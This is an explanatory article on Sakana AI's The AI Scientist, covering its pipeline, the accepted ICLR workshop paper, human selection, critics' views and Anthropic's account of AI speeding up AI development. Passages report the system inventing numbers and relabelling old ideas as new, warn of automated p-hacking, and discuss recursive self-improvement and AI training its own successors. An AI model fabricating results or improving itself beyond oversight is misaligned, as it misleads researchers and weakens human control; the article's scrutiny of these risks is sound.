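# What Sakana AI's The AI Scientist shows about automating AI research

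## What The AI Scientist is and how it produces a paper

The AI Scientist is a software agent that takes a machine-learning research project from a broad topic to a finished paper. It proposes ideas, compares them with the published literature, writes and runs the code for experiments, plots the results, writes the manuscript and scores it. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the system with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

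An agent here is a program in which a foundation model plans steps, runs tools and acts on the results. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that other software can call. The code, prompts and tools around the model are called the scaffold. The Sakana AI team built a scaffold and used other companies' models inside it, and the design lets the team swap one model for another.

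The team picked machine learning because its experiments can usually run entirely on a computer. The system is itself built on machine learning, so its results bear on how much of the work of developing AI could be automated.

### Two papers, only one of them in Nature

Accounts of The AI Scientist involve two papers that are easy to confuse. People wrote one of them, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the system works and how they tested it. Nature published it online on 25 March 2026 after the journal's own peer review.

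The AI Scientist wrote the other paper, *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization*. It reports that adding a certain penalty to the training of a small neural network did not help the network handle new combinations of familiar elements. In 2025 the paper scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. A workshop is a smaller event attached to a conference, with a lower bar for acceptance. As they had decided in advance, Lu and colleagues withdrew every AI-generated submission after review, regardless of the outcome, so the paper is not in the workshop's published record. The Nature article includes it as evidence, with excerpts in a figure and the full text in the supplement.

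Some coverage confused the human-written Nature article with the AI-generated workshop paper. Intelligibberish's *An AI System Just Published Research in Nature After Passing Peer Review* (2026) opens by falsely stating that Nature had published a paper written entirely by an AI system. The headline of Briefly's *How to build an AI Scientist*, an aggregator's summary of a Nature news story, uses "first peer-reviewed paper" to refer to the human-written article, but a reader could easily think it means the AI-generated one. Sakana AI had made the confusion easier a year before by calling the workshop paper a "publication" in the headline of *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), although the company had arranged to withdraw it. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* distinguishes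 the Nature study from the workshop paper.

In August 2024, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented a template-based version of the system, AI Scientist-v1, in *The AI Scientist*. It extends working code that people supply. Sakana AI announced the workshop result on 12 March 2025, as Yeni Şafak reported the next day in *Japan-based tech startup produces 1st AI-generated peer-reviewed scientific paper* (2025). The submission came from a newer, template-free version, AI Scientist-v2, which writes its own code from the start. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) described that version in a preprint in April 2025, and the company released the code with it. Nature received the combined account on 8 July 2025 and accepted it on 11 February 2026.

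The team kept working during those seven months. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a preprint edition of the Nature article with the supplement attached, gives the fullest account of the settings, and one of its example runs is dated 3 August 2025. The article thus combines a workshop test from early 2025 with runs that used later models and different settings. Readers who want to know what produced the accepted paper have to separate the workshop test from those other runs.

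### Ideas and the literature check

Work on a paper begins with an archive of ideas. In each round, the foundation model reads the archive and proposes new ideas that vary or extend those in it, and the system adds these to the archive. This design comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes small changes to existing solutions and keeps a diverse collection of the results. In The AI Scientist, the language model makes the changes. Each entry contains a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own ratings of the idea's interestingness, novelty and feasibility, each from 1 to 10.

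In the template-based version, the prompt tells the model it is an "ambitious AI PhD student" and includes the code that the experiments must modify. That code reproduces a small training run, such as training a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. The prompt limits the model to experiments that are feasible with this code and need no other data sets. For each test run, the team seeded the archive with one or two simple ideas, such as changing the learning rate, and had the system generate fifty more.

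The model then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for prior work. It can search up to ten times, and each search returns the abstracts of the ten best matches. The system discards an idea that overlaps heavily with an existing paper. Because the same model writes the search queries and decides whether the results count as prior work, it can miss an earlier paper that describes the same idea in unfamiliar terms.

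The template-free version starts from a text description of a subject rather than from code. The workshop run used the organisers' theme, the limits of deep learning in practice, including approaches that had given disappointing results. The model then drafts something like a short grant proposal, with a hypothesis, related work, an abstract, a list of experiments and a statement of risks. It has to search the literature at least once before it finalises a proposal, so it can use what it finds to revise the idea as well as to reject it.

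The system may carry out only a fraction of what it proposes. For the paper that later passed review, the model proposed testing its penalty on two standard language benchmarks, on machine translation and on turning questions into database queries. The finished paper covers only synthetic arithmetic expressions.

### Experiments in the template-based version

The template-based version hands the chosen idea to Aider, an open-source coding assistant that edits existing programs. Aider plans a list of experiments, changes the template code for the first one and runs it. It then receives the results, writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal, revises the plan and goes on to the next. Lu and colleagues set the limits as follows:

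- up to five experiments for each idea
- up to four attempts to repair the code after an experiment fails
- two hours of running time for each experiment

When a run crashes or times out, the system passes the error message back to Aider, which writes a patch and tries again.

In 2024 Lu and colleagues put the cost of these runs at less than $15 a paper. Yamada and colleagues report that a full run of about fifty ideas on one template took about twelve hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Many ideas never became complete papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers in these tests, completed papers for 37 of 51 ideas on the template for diffusion models (here, small image-style generators), 25 of 51 on another template, and 19 of 52 on the template for language models.

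The team redesigned the experimental part because of two weaknesses. A person had to write a new template for every topic. The experiments also ran in sequence, each building on the one before, so a poor early choice affected all the later ones. Yamada and colleagues observed in 2025 that this often resulted in "short-sighted experimentation".

### Tree search in the template-free version

The template-free version replaces the single line of experiments with a tree search, which tries many variants of an experiment as branches and continues from the most promising. Each experiment is a node that stores the plan in words, the code, the results, the running time, the figures, other models' comments on all of these, and a record of any error.

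A node starts when the model writes a short plan and a complete Python program to carry it out. The scaffold then runs the program. If the program crashes, the scaffold saves the error message and marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the saved results and sends the plots to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and is prompted to critique the plots as a scientist would. The node is also marked as buggy if a plot lacks a legend, has an unclear label or is misleading. A node that passes both checks counts as working.

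The system then picks several nodes to expand in parallel. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy node, and the model uses the old code, the error message and the comments on the plots to write a corrected program. Otherwise, a language model compares the working nodes' results, how their training went and the quality of their plots, and chooses the best one to improve. A separate prompt tells the model to name the biggest problem in that experiment and plan a fix. It also tells the model to "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because the scaffold deals with that later by repeating experiments.

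For the workshop run, the team set the probability of picking a buggy node to 1.0 and limited each chain of repairs to three steps. Presumably the search improved a working node only when there was no buggy node it could still try to repair. In later runs, the team lowered the probability to 0.2 and raised the limit to four steps, which left far more of the search for improving working experiments.

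A component called the experiment progress manager divides the search into four stages, each with its own tree and its own budget of nodes. At the end of a stage, a language model compares the finished branches and selects one node as the root of the next tree, and the system does not expand the rest of the old tree any further. The table lists the stages and the budgets that Yamada and colleagues report for the workshop run and for the later runs that compared foundation models.

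| Stage | Purpose | Ends when | Nodes, workshop run | Nodes, later runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a minimal prototype working | The code runs without errors | 21 | 16 or 20 |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training is stable and the code works on at least two data sets | 12 | 16 or 20 |
| 3. Research agenda | Run the experiments that the idea calls for | The node budget runs out | 12 | 16 |
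| 4. Ablation studies | Remove or change parts of the method to see which ones matter | The node budget runs out | 12 | 16 |

The team describes the end of stage 2 in two ways. In the main text of the Nature article, the stage ends when the condition in the table is met. In the supplement, it ends when the new code beats a baseline. The second rule is looser than it sounds, because the language model itself chooses the measures for that comparison, just after forming the idea.

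Some nodes are specialized. Hyperparameter nodes in stage 2 and ablation nodes in stage 4 keep track of what earlier nodes tested, to avoid repeating it. Replication nodes rerun their parent experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and an aggregation node combines the results into figures with averages and standard deviations.

The workshop budget totals 57 nodes, with more than a third set aside for getting a working prototype. Each node could run for up to an hour. The team allowed at most 15 hours to produce a whole paper, which is feasible because nodes run in parallel. Most papers took between several hours and the full 15.

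The example run from August 2025 shows what the stages do in practice. Its topic was a familiar fault in image classifiers, which often rely on a misleading cue, such as the colour of a digit, in place of its shape. The system proposed training a classifier on the loss

ℓ + λ‖∂ℓ/∂α‖²

where ℓ is the ordinary training error, α controls how much colour the image has, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the error changes when the colour changes, so the penalty pushes the classifier to ignore colour.

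In stage 1 the system built a small version on coloured handwritten digits. In stage 2 it tuned the settings and added a second data set, coloured pictures of clothing. It scored the method by accuracy on whichever combination of class and colour the classifier handled worst. The penalty raised this accuracy by one percentage point on the digits, from 94.4% to 95.4%, but lowered it from 31.5% to 31.1% on the clothing. In stage 3 the system introduced a revised form of the penalty, a stronger network and a third data set of tinted photographs. In one of the stage 4 studies it compared a constant λ with three ways of varying it during training. These steps resemble the routine of an empirical machine-learning project.

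People still helped supply the data. The prompt lists ten example data sets from Hugging Face, a public repository, and the system can write the code to load them. For data stored elsewhere, someone has to download the files and add instructions to the prompt. One of the other two papers the team submitted to the workshop, on detecting crop pests, used a data set that the researchers had chosen and prepared this way.

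### Writing and reviewing the paper

Both versions write the paper from the record of the experiments. The template-based version has Aider fill in a blank conference template one section at a time, from introduction to conclusion, using the notes and plots. The prompt permits only results that the code produced and citations that exist. The system then searches Semantic Scholar for papers to cite, in up to 20 rounds, and the model writes a reason for including each one. Finally, the system edits the draft to remove repetition, compiles the document, and corrects formatting errors in up to five rounds.

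In the template-free version, a language model condenses the tree into a journal. The system gathers the saved data into a final set of figures, and the language model then uses the journal to write the whole manuscript in a single pass. It revises the manuscript using a list of formatting errors, the current page count and comments from the vision-language model. The vision-language model receives an image of each figure with its caption and the sentences that mention it, and checks whether they agree and whether the same figure appears twice.

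For the workshop run, the team's prompt included the venue's name, its interest in negative and inconclusive results, and its four-page limit. Nobody edited the ideas, code or text during a run, but the researchers chose which ideas to pursue and which finished manuscripts to submit.

In the last step, a separate AI component called the Automated Reviewer scores the paper using a major conference's review guidelines and decides whether to accept or reject it.

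### Which models made the accepted paper

The Nature article can give a wrong impression of which models produced the accepted workshop paper, because its methods section describes the system as it stood at publication. Lu and colleagues name OpenAI's o3 for generating ideas and criticising code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for writing code, GPT-4o for reading figures and o4-mini for the review stage. However, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 cannot have contributed to the accepted paper, because Sakana AI announced the workshop result on 12 March 2025 and the versions the team used are dated 16 April and 14 May 2025.

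In their 2025 preprint, Yamada and colleagues name the second release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that wrote the code, and GPT-4o as the one that gave feedback on results and figures and summarised the experiments. For revising the manuscript, they mention "reasoning models such as o1". Their table of models has no entry for generating ideas, so it is unclear which model did that. The named models all date from 2024. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is from October, and the o1 version that the team later tested is from December.

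The workshop result is therefore evidence of what models from 2024 could do inside this scaffold. We can infer little from it about whether the limits of newer models are high or low. The node budgets also need careful reading, because the larger ones in the table are from the later runs.

### Tasks, projects and self-improvement

AI R&D automation means AI systems developing AI by choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging results. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger idea that AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building its own successor. Much of the disagreement about The AI Scientist comes from people switching between these ideas without saying so. It also helps to separate what a system does from what its results are useful for.

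Software has long automated single research tasks. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and one of the senior authors, gave Scientific American the example of protein folding, where people define a narrow problem and the AI solves it. OpenAI's Deep Research, which finds and summarises existing material, is broader, but Yamada and colleagues point out that it cannot design or run a new experiment.

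To automate a whole project, the team joined such tasks together so that the output of each becomes the input of the next without a person in between. "We're saying the AI gets to be the scientist," Clune told the magazine. That description fits what happens during a single run fairly well, but it fits the steps before and after less well, because people supplied the topic and picked the manuscripts to submit.

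AI can produce findings that improve later AI systems without automating whole research projects. In 2024 Sakana AI worked with researchers at Oxford and Cambridge on LLM-Squared, in which a language model searched for better ways to train language models. According to Sakana AI, the model discovered and wrote a training algorithm, DiscoPOP, that was among the best of its kind. The system handled one well-defined task and wrote no papers, but it produced a tool for training AI. The AI Scientist, by contrast, went through every step of a project to produce its accepted paper, and found that a training method for a small network did not work.

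Recursive self-improvement also requires the findings to go back into the system that produced them. The 2024 design did this in a modest way, with an archive that could store finished ideas and their review scores for the model to read before proposing more. Lu and colleagues wrote that the system could "in principle" run in an open-ended loop and build on its earlier discoveries. On its web page about the first version, Sakana AI left out that qualification and wrote that the system "can run in an open-ended loop". Clune was more careful when the Nature article came out. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he said that discoveries building on the system's own earlier ones could follow "with additional research".

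Even a working loop of that kind would not be recursive self-improvement. It would add papers to an archive, but no step in the pipeline retrains the foundation models or rewrites the scaffold. Recursive self-improvement would require a finding to change the models or the scaffold, and the changed system to do better research as a result. Sakana AI has since set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, whose task it describes as "redesigning the AI development process itself with AI".

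## What the authors, the critics and the frontier laboratories say it implies

By mid-2026 there were three main views of what The AI Scientist implies. Its developers see it as an early version of a system that will soon work far better and may eventually improve itself. Critics agree that it can produce passable papers but do not think this is the same as advancing AI. The third view, which concerns AI R&D automation in general, is that the evidence that matters is what happens inside the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable foundation models.

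### The authors' case

Shengran Hu, a co-author and PhD student, made the most ambitious claim, saying in the University of British Columbia's article about the research that the system "opens doors to recursive self-improvement" because it could use its discoveries to get better at making further ones. In principle, a good enough finding about training or agents could go into the system's next version. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins could not use its results to improve itself in this way. Hu described self-improvement as something the work could lead to, and did not say that the system had done it.

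Jeff Clune's forecast depends on whole scientific communities of AI agents building on earlier discoveries, as human scientists do. Clune told Scientific American that in the short term there would be "a lot of slop and garbage", which peer review would have to cope with. Later, Clune expects AI systems to be far better at science than people, who will mostly curate what the systems find. Poor papers today are consistent with this forecast, but it would be evidence against it if their quality stopped rising while the underlying models kept improving.

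Lu and colleagues make this argument most fully in Nature. The Automated Reviewer gave the system's papers higher scores when the team used newer foundation models, and also when it allowed larger budgets for experiments. Models are getting cheaper to run and more capable, so the team expects later versions of the system to be much better. It also generalises from the history of machine learning that once something begins to work, even with clear flaws, a few years of more computing power, better models and better techniques can take it past human performance.

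The team also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling every seven months. If that continued, many of the system's failures in writing and debugging code might soon disappear. This is a serious argument because failed code was one of the system's main limitations, and better models tend to fix such problems.

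Lu and colleagues also list weaknesses that have not followed the pattern. Neural networks are still easy to fool with inputs designed for the purpose, a fault that Clune and two co-authors documented in 2015. Language models still state false things with confidence. The team writes that such problems could persist and keep people from trusting the output of systems like this one. It also leaves open whether AI can produce ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps of science. Confident error matters most for self-improvement, because a system that reports a false gain and then builds on it gets worse.

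The authors also don't make large claims for the papers the system writes. Clune calls them "okay but not great". He says some of the ideas seemed truly creative, but the execution was weak and the parts did not fit together well. According to Briefly's summary of Nature's news story, David Ha, a co-founder of Sakana AI, has said that the output does not match the best human papers.

The Vector Institute, one of the academic partners, calls the present system "a floor, not a ceiling" in a July 2026 post, which AI agents drafted and people edited. The institute expects researchers to spend their time directing such systems, asking the right questions and judging which results matter. Hu and Clune also expect the system to improve, but the institute's forecast is more modest than theirs because people would still decide where research goes.

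### How the wording differs

The authors make stronger claims in some documents than in others. The table compares three from 2026: the preprint of the Nature article, the published version, and Sakana AI's announcement of its publication.

| Subject | Preprint edition | Nature article | Sakana AI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated paper passing peer review | "the first instance" | "an example" | "the first fully AI-generated paper" to do so |
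| Automating research end to end | "the first pipeline" to achieve it | "a pipeline" that achieves it | shown to be possible "for the first time" |
| The workshop's review | "a lower bar" | "a lower bar" | "rigorous, blind, human" review |
| Better scores with newer models | "a clear trend" | "a clear trend" | "a clear scaling law" |
| Naive or underdeveloped ideas | among "common failure modes" | among "common failure modes" | "occasionally" produced |
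| What follows once a capability works | it "can exceed human performance" | it "can exceed human performance" | it "becomes superhuman surprisingly soon" |

The preprint edition came out after Nature had published the article online, but it makes stronger claims, presumably because it keeps wording from before the journal's final edits. In an editorial the same week, *AI scientists are changing research* (2026), reprinted in the Gambian newspaper The Point, Nature's editors wrote that peer review had led the team to tone down its original statements about automating the whole research process, because people had helped pick out the most promising outputs. Peer review also led the team to say more about the system's weaknesses and about ethics.

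The article in Nature uses some of the same strong language as the announcement, so the contrast between them is not simply one of caution and hype. Lu and colleagues also describe peer review in general as "rigorous, blind". They compare the workshop submission to a Turing test, which judges a machine by whether people can tell it from a human, and end on "the dawn of a new era", a phrase that Sakana AI repeats.

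Lu and colleagues report that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, that two of their three papers fell short, and that none would have met the bar for the main conference. Sakana AI's announcement mentions none of this, and these omissions matter more than its adjectives. Someone who read only the announcement would know that a paper had scored above the acceptance threshold, but not how low the threshold was or how often the system missed it.

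The claim to be first is also less secure than the announcement suggests. Sakana AI called the workshop paper the first "to our knowledge" in March 2025, but dropped that qualification a year later. Scientific American mentions two competing claims. The Autoscience Institute said ICLR workshops had accepted papers from its system before The AI Scientist's. Another company, Intology, said its system, Zochi, had passed review for the main proceedings of a leading conference on language technology, although people checked the results before submission and dealt with the reviewers.

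Which group was first matters little for AI R&D automation. But if the rival claims are right, several teams reached a similar point at about the same time with different scaffolds. That would suggest that much of the ability came from the foundation models available to all of them.

"Scaling law" is the most misleading phrase of the set. In machine learning it usually means a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the amount of computing power, data or parameters used in training. Developers value these formulas for estimating how good a large model will be before paying to train it. Sakana AI applies the term to a plot of the Automated Reviewer's scores against the models' release dates. The Nature article's word for this, "trend", is accurate. A release date is not an input that developers can increase, and it stands in for many changes at once. The team also found that scores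 rose with the number of experiments in the tree search, which is closer to the usual meaning of "scaling law", but the announcement does not use the term for that result.

The differences between the claims about the future matter for the same reason. A few past cases are enough to support the claim that a capability can exceed human performance, but the exceptions that Lu and colleagues list count against the prediction that it will do so surprisingly soon.

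### The critics' case

A paper usually takes months of work, so its existence is some evidence that somebody thought the question worth the trouble. Nature's editors argue that AI-generated papers destroy this long-standing, if rough, link between the effort authors put in and the value of the work. When a system can write a paper in hours, the number of papers it produces, and even the number that pass review, is a poor guide to how much anyone has learned.

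The journal's editors called the accepted workshop paper's finding "underwhelming" and wrote that they published the research because of how the work was done. They argued that readers need to know how such systems operate, and where they fail, to judge their likely effect on science. As of March 2026, the editors considered the output of AI research assistants, including those on trial at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, "rarely innovative so far".

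They also warned that a program can keep changing an analysis until a result looks statistically significant, which is called p-hacking when people do it. The program could then fill journals with papers that add nothing to knowledge. A company that uses AI to search for better ways of training models runs the same risk. If it tries enough variants, some will look like improvements by luck.

Some researchers compare AI to the calculator, which freed people from arithmetic to use their skills elsewhere. In a passage excerpted by Information for Practice (2026), a digest of research news, the editors reply that nobody had to worry that a calculator's answer was wrong. Having to check every result reduces the time that a fast AI system saves.

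In the same editorial, however, the editors called the abilities of current models a "huge technological feat". They pointed to a recent theoretical physics preprint in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had played an essential part. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist with no role in the work, described it as "journal-level research". The editors doubted systems that produce papers without much human direction, but they did not deny that AI can contribute to good research.

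Outside researchers were similarly unimpressed by the acceptance. Jodi Schneider, who studies information science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student would also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of them. Jakob Macke, a machine-learning professor, says in an article for the German broadcaster DW (Sachs, 2026, *AI researchers are coming*) that not all scientists regard an accepted workshop paper as a real peer-reviewed article. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, saw no "real novelty" in the approach. Her criticism concerns the scaffold and has less bearing on automation than the other two, because a system made of familiar parts could still do useful research.

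Schneider also estimates that a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper, whereas The AI Scientist took at most 15 hours. Clune put the cost at around $140. A company that could use mediocre students' work could now have a great deal of it. The critics would answer that thousands of mediocre papers do not add up to one good one, and that people have to read every one to judge its quality. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expects AI-written papers to make the problems of peer review "much worse".

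Sachs reports a further worry, from the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett, that heavy reliance on AI could lead to a "monoculture of science", in which people neglect research that does not suit AI. The AI Scientist's design has a bias of this kind. Each experiment has to finish within an hour, which rules out studying training effects that appear only in very large models.

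In the most detailed outside assessment, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) called the system "a significant leap forward" and described its faults as "technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers". They tested the template-based version and found failed experiments, invented numbers and old ideas that the system had labelled as new. In the assessment's best-known line, which DW and others repeated, they compared the papers to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They also warned that a reviewer who only skimmed the papers might not be able to tell them from human work.

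Beel and colleagues had reason to be strict, given Sakana AI's 2024 claims, which they quote, of a "new era in scientific discovery" and of automated review with "near-human accuracy". They tested an older version of the system than the one that wrote the workshop paper, and they conclude that it fell short of these claims but that its successors might not. They call the goal Artificial Research Intelligence, meaning AI whose research nobody can distinguish from a human's, and they consider it a prerequisite for superintelligence. Their view of where research is heading is therefore closer to Clune's than to that of Liakata, who thinks the future lies in people and agents working together, with people scrutinising the process.

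In a later post for the Intelligent Systems Group at the University of Siegen, Joeran Beel called the system "both flawed and remarkable" and wrote that nobody should dismiss it as a gimmick. The post also describes a dispute about originality. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi had found that up to a third of the AI-generated papers they tested reused earlier ideas without credit. The AI Scientist's developers replied that many of the missing citations were omissions that human authors also make. That is a fair reply to an accusation of plagiarism, but it does not answer the critics' main point, because a paper that repeats a known idea does not advance the field even if the omission was an honest mistake.

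The critics thus have a good case that getting a paper accepted is different from contributing to AI. They have shown much less about where the technology is heading, and some do not disagree with the authors about that. Aaron Schein, a data scientist at the University of Chicago who helped organise the workshop, told Scientific American that the technology is "only going to get better".

### Evidence from inside the companies

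Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out the third view in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. They discuss the automation of AI development in general and do not mention The AI Scientist. They start by arguing that public benchmarks measure what a model can do but cannot measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. For that, they write, "we need direct evidence from within AI companies".

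Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, running the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. In both, employees take on more open-ended work as they gain experience. New staff carry out tasks that others specify. Later they receive a goal and work out the method themselves, and the most senior people decide which problems to work on.

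By Anthropic's account, which rests largely on its own records, Claude had reached most of these stages by the spring of 2026. It could work out how to reach a goal, and it could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it was still much weaker at choosing the goals. Favaro and Clark say people keep an advantage, for now, in judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

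This is nearly the opposite of what Clune said about The AI Scientist, whose ideas seemed better than its execution. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, since the workshop paper came from 2024 models and Anthropic was describing Claude in 2026, after two more years of progress in coding. If so, execution improved much as Lu and colleagues predicted. The two accounts also concern different tasks. Having a creative idea for a workshop paper is much easier than deciding what a company should use its computing power for.

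Favaro and Clark then take up an obvious objection. Perhaps the part of the work that people still do is the part that matters most, in which case Claude is a capable assistant but cannot drive progress on its own. They answer it in three ways:

- Sudden insights are rare in AI. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was one, but ideas of that size arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is good at this work.
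- AI would speed up research even if it never acquired good judgement. People would spend their time setting directions, and each of them could steer far more work than before.
- Judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. Favaro and Clark compare it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models also once failed to do.

The first answer lends some support to The AI Scientist, whose tree search is a small version of the routine that Favaro and Clark describe. But the difference in scale is very large. A repair that works on a small network in an hour may not help with a model that takes months to train.

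The second answer has a limit, and Favaro and Clark name it themselves. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, states that the parts of a process that do not speed up set a ceiling on the speed of the whole. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Favaro and Clark put the share of work that consists of setting directions at a single-digit percentage. Suppose that it is 5%, that people do it no faster than before, and that everything else takes no time at all. Research would then go 20 times as fast and no faster. At 9% the ceiling would be about 11 times, and at 1% it would be 100 times. These are only illustrations, but they show how much depends on a share that nobody has measured precisely. Anthropic had already run into one such limit, as Claude wrote code faster than people could review it.

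The third answer restates the authors' argument about The AI Scientist, that AI systems first do a thing badly and later do it well. Both arguments rely on METR's measurements, although the Nature article gives a doubling time of seven months and Anthropic, by June 2026, put it at roughly four. They also share a weakness, because it is easy to collect examples of abilities that models did acquire. Favaro and Clark concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce this kind of judgement.

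They describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, either because scaling up models does not give them judgement or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. They think the evidence points to this one. In the third, AI systems design and train their own successors, and the supply of computing power determines how fast progress goes. They write that this third future is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They want AI developers to have a way to slow down or pause together, and to verify that the others are doing so.

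Six months earlier, in December 2025, OpenAI had described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Favaro and Clark are right that a company's own records can show things that no public test can, and faster research should appear there first. But outsiders cannot inspect most of those records, and Anthropic sells the model whose abilities it is describing. The AI Scientist's code and papers, by contrast, are public, so anyone can check what it did, but it worked on small problems far from the training of a frontier model.

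### Where the views part

The three views disagree on four questions, and evidence can help with each of them.

- What does the acceptance prove? Lu and colleagues treat it as a kind of Turing test for science, while Schneider compares it to the record of a mediocre student.
- Does the trend continue? The authors and Anthropic expect it to, and several critics agree. But the authors' evidence is a rise in scores from an AI reviewer, which may not mean better research.
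- Has anyone automated research judgement? Clune's description of the system as the scientist implies that the team has. Anthropic, with much newer models, reported that people were still better at choosing what to work on.
- Do the findings feed back into better AI? Hu's hope of self-improvement depends on it. A system could write any number of acceptable papers without one of them changing how anybody builds the next model.

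## What passing workshop review proves

The details of the workshop experiment support a reading between Lu and colleagues' comparison to a Turing test and Jodi Schneider's comparison to a mediocre student. The AI Scientist can produce a paper that specialists take for an ordinary workshop contribution when they read it in the usual way, but how often it can do so is still almost unknown. The experiment also shows how much a workshop review can miss, because the main test in the accepted paper could not have answered the question it was meant to answer.

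### Three papers among 43

The team submitted papers only to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers consented, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia gave its approval. Sakana AI and the organisers agreed on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers, who reviewed 43 in all. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any that might be AI-generated.

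One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33. Lu and colleagues report that this was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions, or about 19th place. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, or about 30 papers if that rate applies to all 43. The paper therefore ranked clearly above the cutoff and scored higher than many papers written by people.

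The other two papers did not pass. One studied how wrong labels in the training data affect a model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Yamada and colleagues published two reviews of it, and both reviewers gave it a 3, a clear rejection. The other paper was about recognising crop pests in photographs. Its reviewers gave it scores of 3, 7 and 4, so it might have passed with different reviewers.

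The workshop never formally accepted the paper that scored 6.33. The organisers knew that the team would withdraw it, so they skipped the meta-review, in which they weigh the reviews and make the final decision. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage. But the organisers told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted it, and the scores give little reason to doubt them.

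The comparison with a Turing test is harder to defend. These reviewers had to decide whether a paper was good enough for the workshop, not whether its author was a machine or a person. A dull but competent paper can meet that standard, whoever wrote it.

The team also reviewed the three papers itself. It gave the successful paper 4 out of 10 and the others 2 each by the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year, and concluded that none of them belonged there. By the workshop's standard, it gave the successful paper 5 and the others 3 each, so it would have rejected those two.

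### What people chose

People decided what to keep at three points, though nobody edited the papers. They first checked whether an idea suited the workshop and whether current language models could realistically carry it out. They then dropped experimental attempts if the code failed, the design did not match the hypothesis, or the early stages of the tree search produced no working node. Finally, they checked the drafts for missing citations and figures, unclear legends, repeated figures and excess length.

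The Nature article sums up these criteria as fit with the topic, correct code and correct formatting. In the 2025 preprint, Yamada and colleagues write that they also picked the best manuscript for each idea by its "overall coherence and scientific quality". Three of the eight authors list among their contributions reading many AI-generated papers to select the submissions.

The table combines the selection figures from Lu and colleagues with the scores that Yamada and colleagues published.

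| Submission | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Workshop scores | Team's own workshop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (accepted) | 25 | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 | 5 |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 | 3 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | | |

The system wrote 37 papers to supply three, and 24 of them were versions of the one that passed. In 2025 the team had described one manuscript per run, which does not fit 24 write-ups from eight attempts, so presumably the team had the system write up some experiments several times. The team had also said that each of the two batches contained roughly twenty ideas, far fewer than the 136 in the later figures for the applied batch.

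For the pest paper, people also changed the prompt to favour practical fields such as finance, agriculture and public health, and picked several data sets from Kaggle, a public repository. They then searched the 136 ideas for one that matched the data set of pest photographs, and cut that data set to a tenth of its size to save time.

Lu and colleagues answer the objection that people did part of the work by arguing that, without the filtering, the same papers would still have existed, "just along with other papers" and at a greater total cost. This reply holds if the question is whether the system can ever write such a paper, because choosing a manuscript does not change its text, which is entirely the system's work. Yamada and colleagues were asking that question. They wanted to see whether at least one paper could survive review, and left the success rate for later work.

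The reply is much weaker as an argument about automating research. Choosing which questions to pursue and which results to report is part of research, and here people did much of it. A program that printed every possible four-page text would also print the accepted paper, but whoever found it would have done all of the research. The AI Scientist is nothing like that program, since at least one write-up in 24 was good enough. Still, the more write-ups there are to choose from, the less it shows that one of them is good.

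Yamada and colleagues compare the selection to the way a professor looks over many students' work and decides what is ready to submit. The comparison is apt, but it does not help their case, because a professor who does this is doing research. They add that they could have avoided even the final choice by sending every paper to peer review, but then human reviewers would have made the choice.

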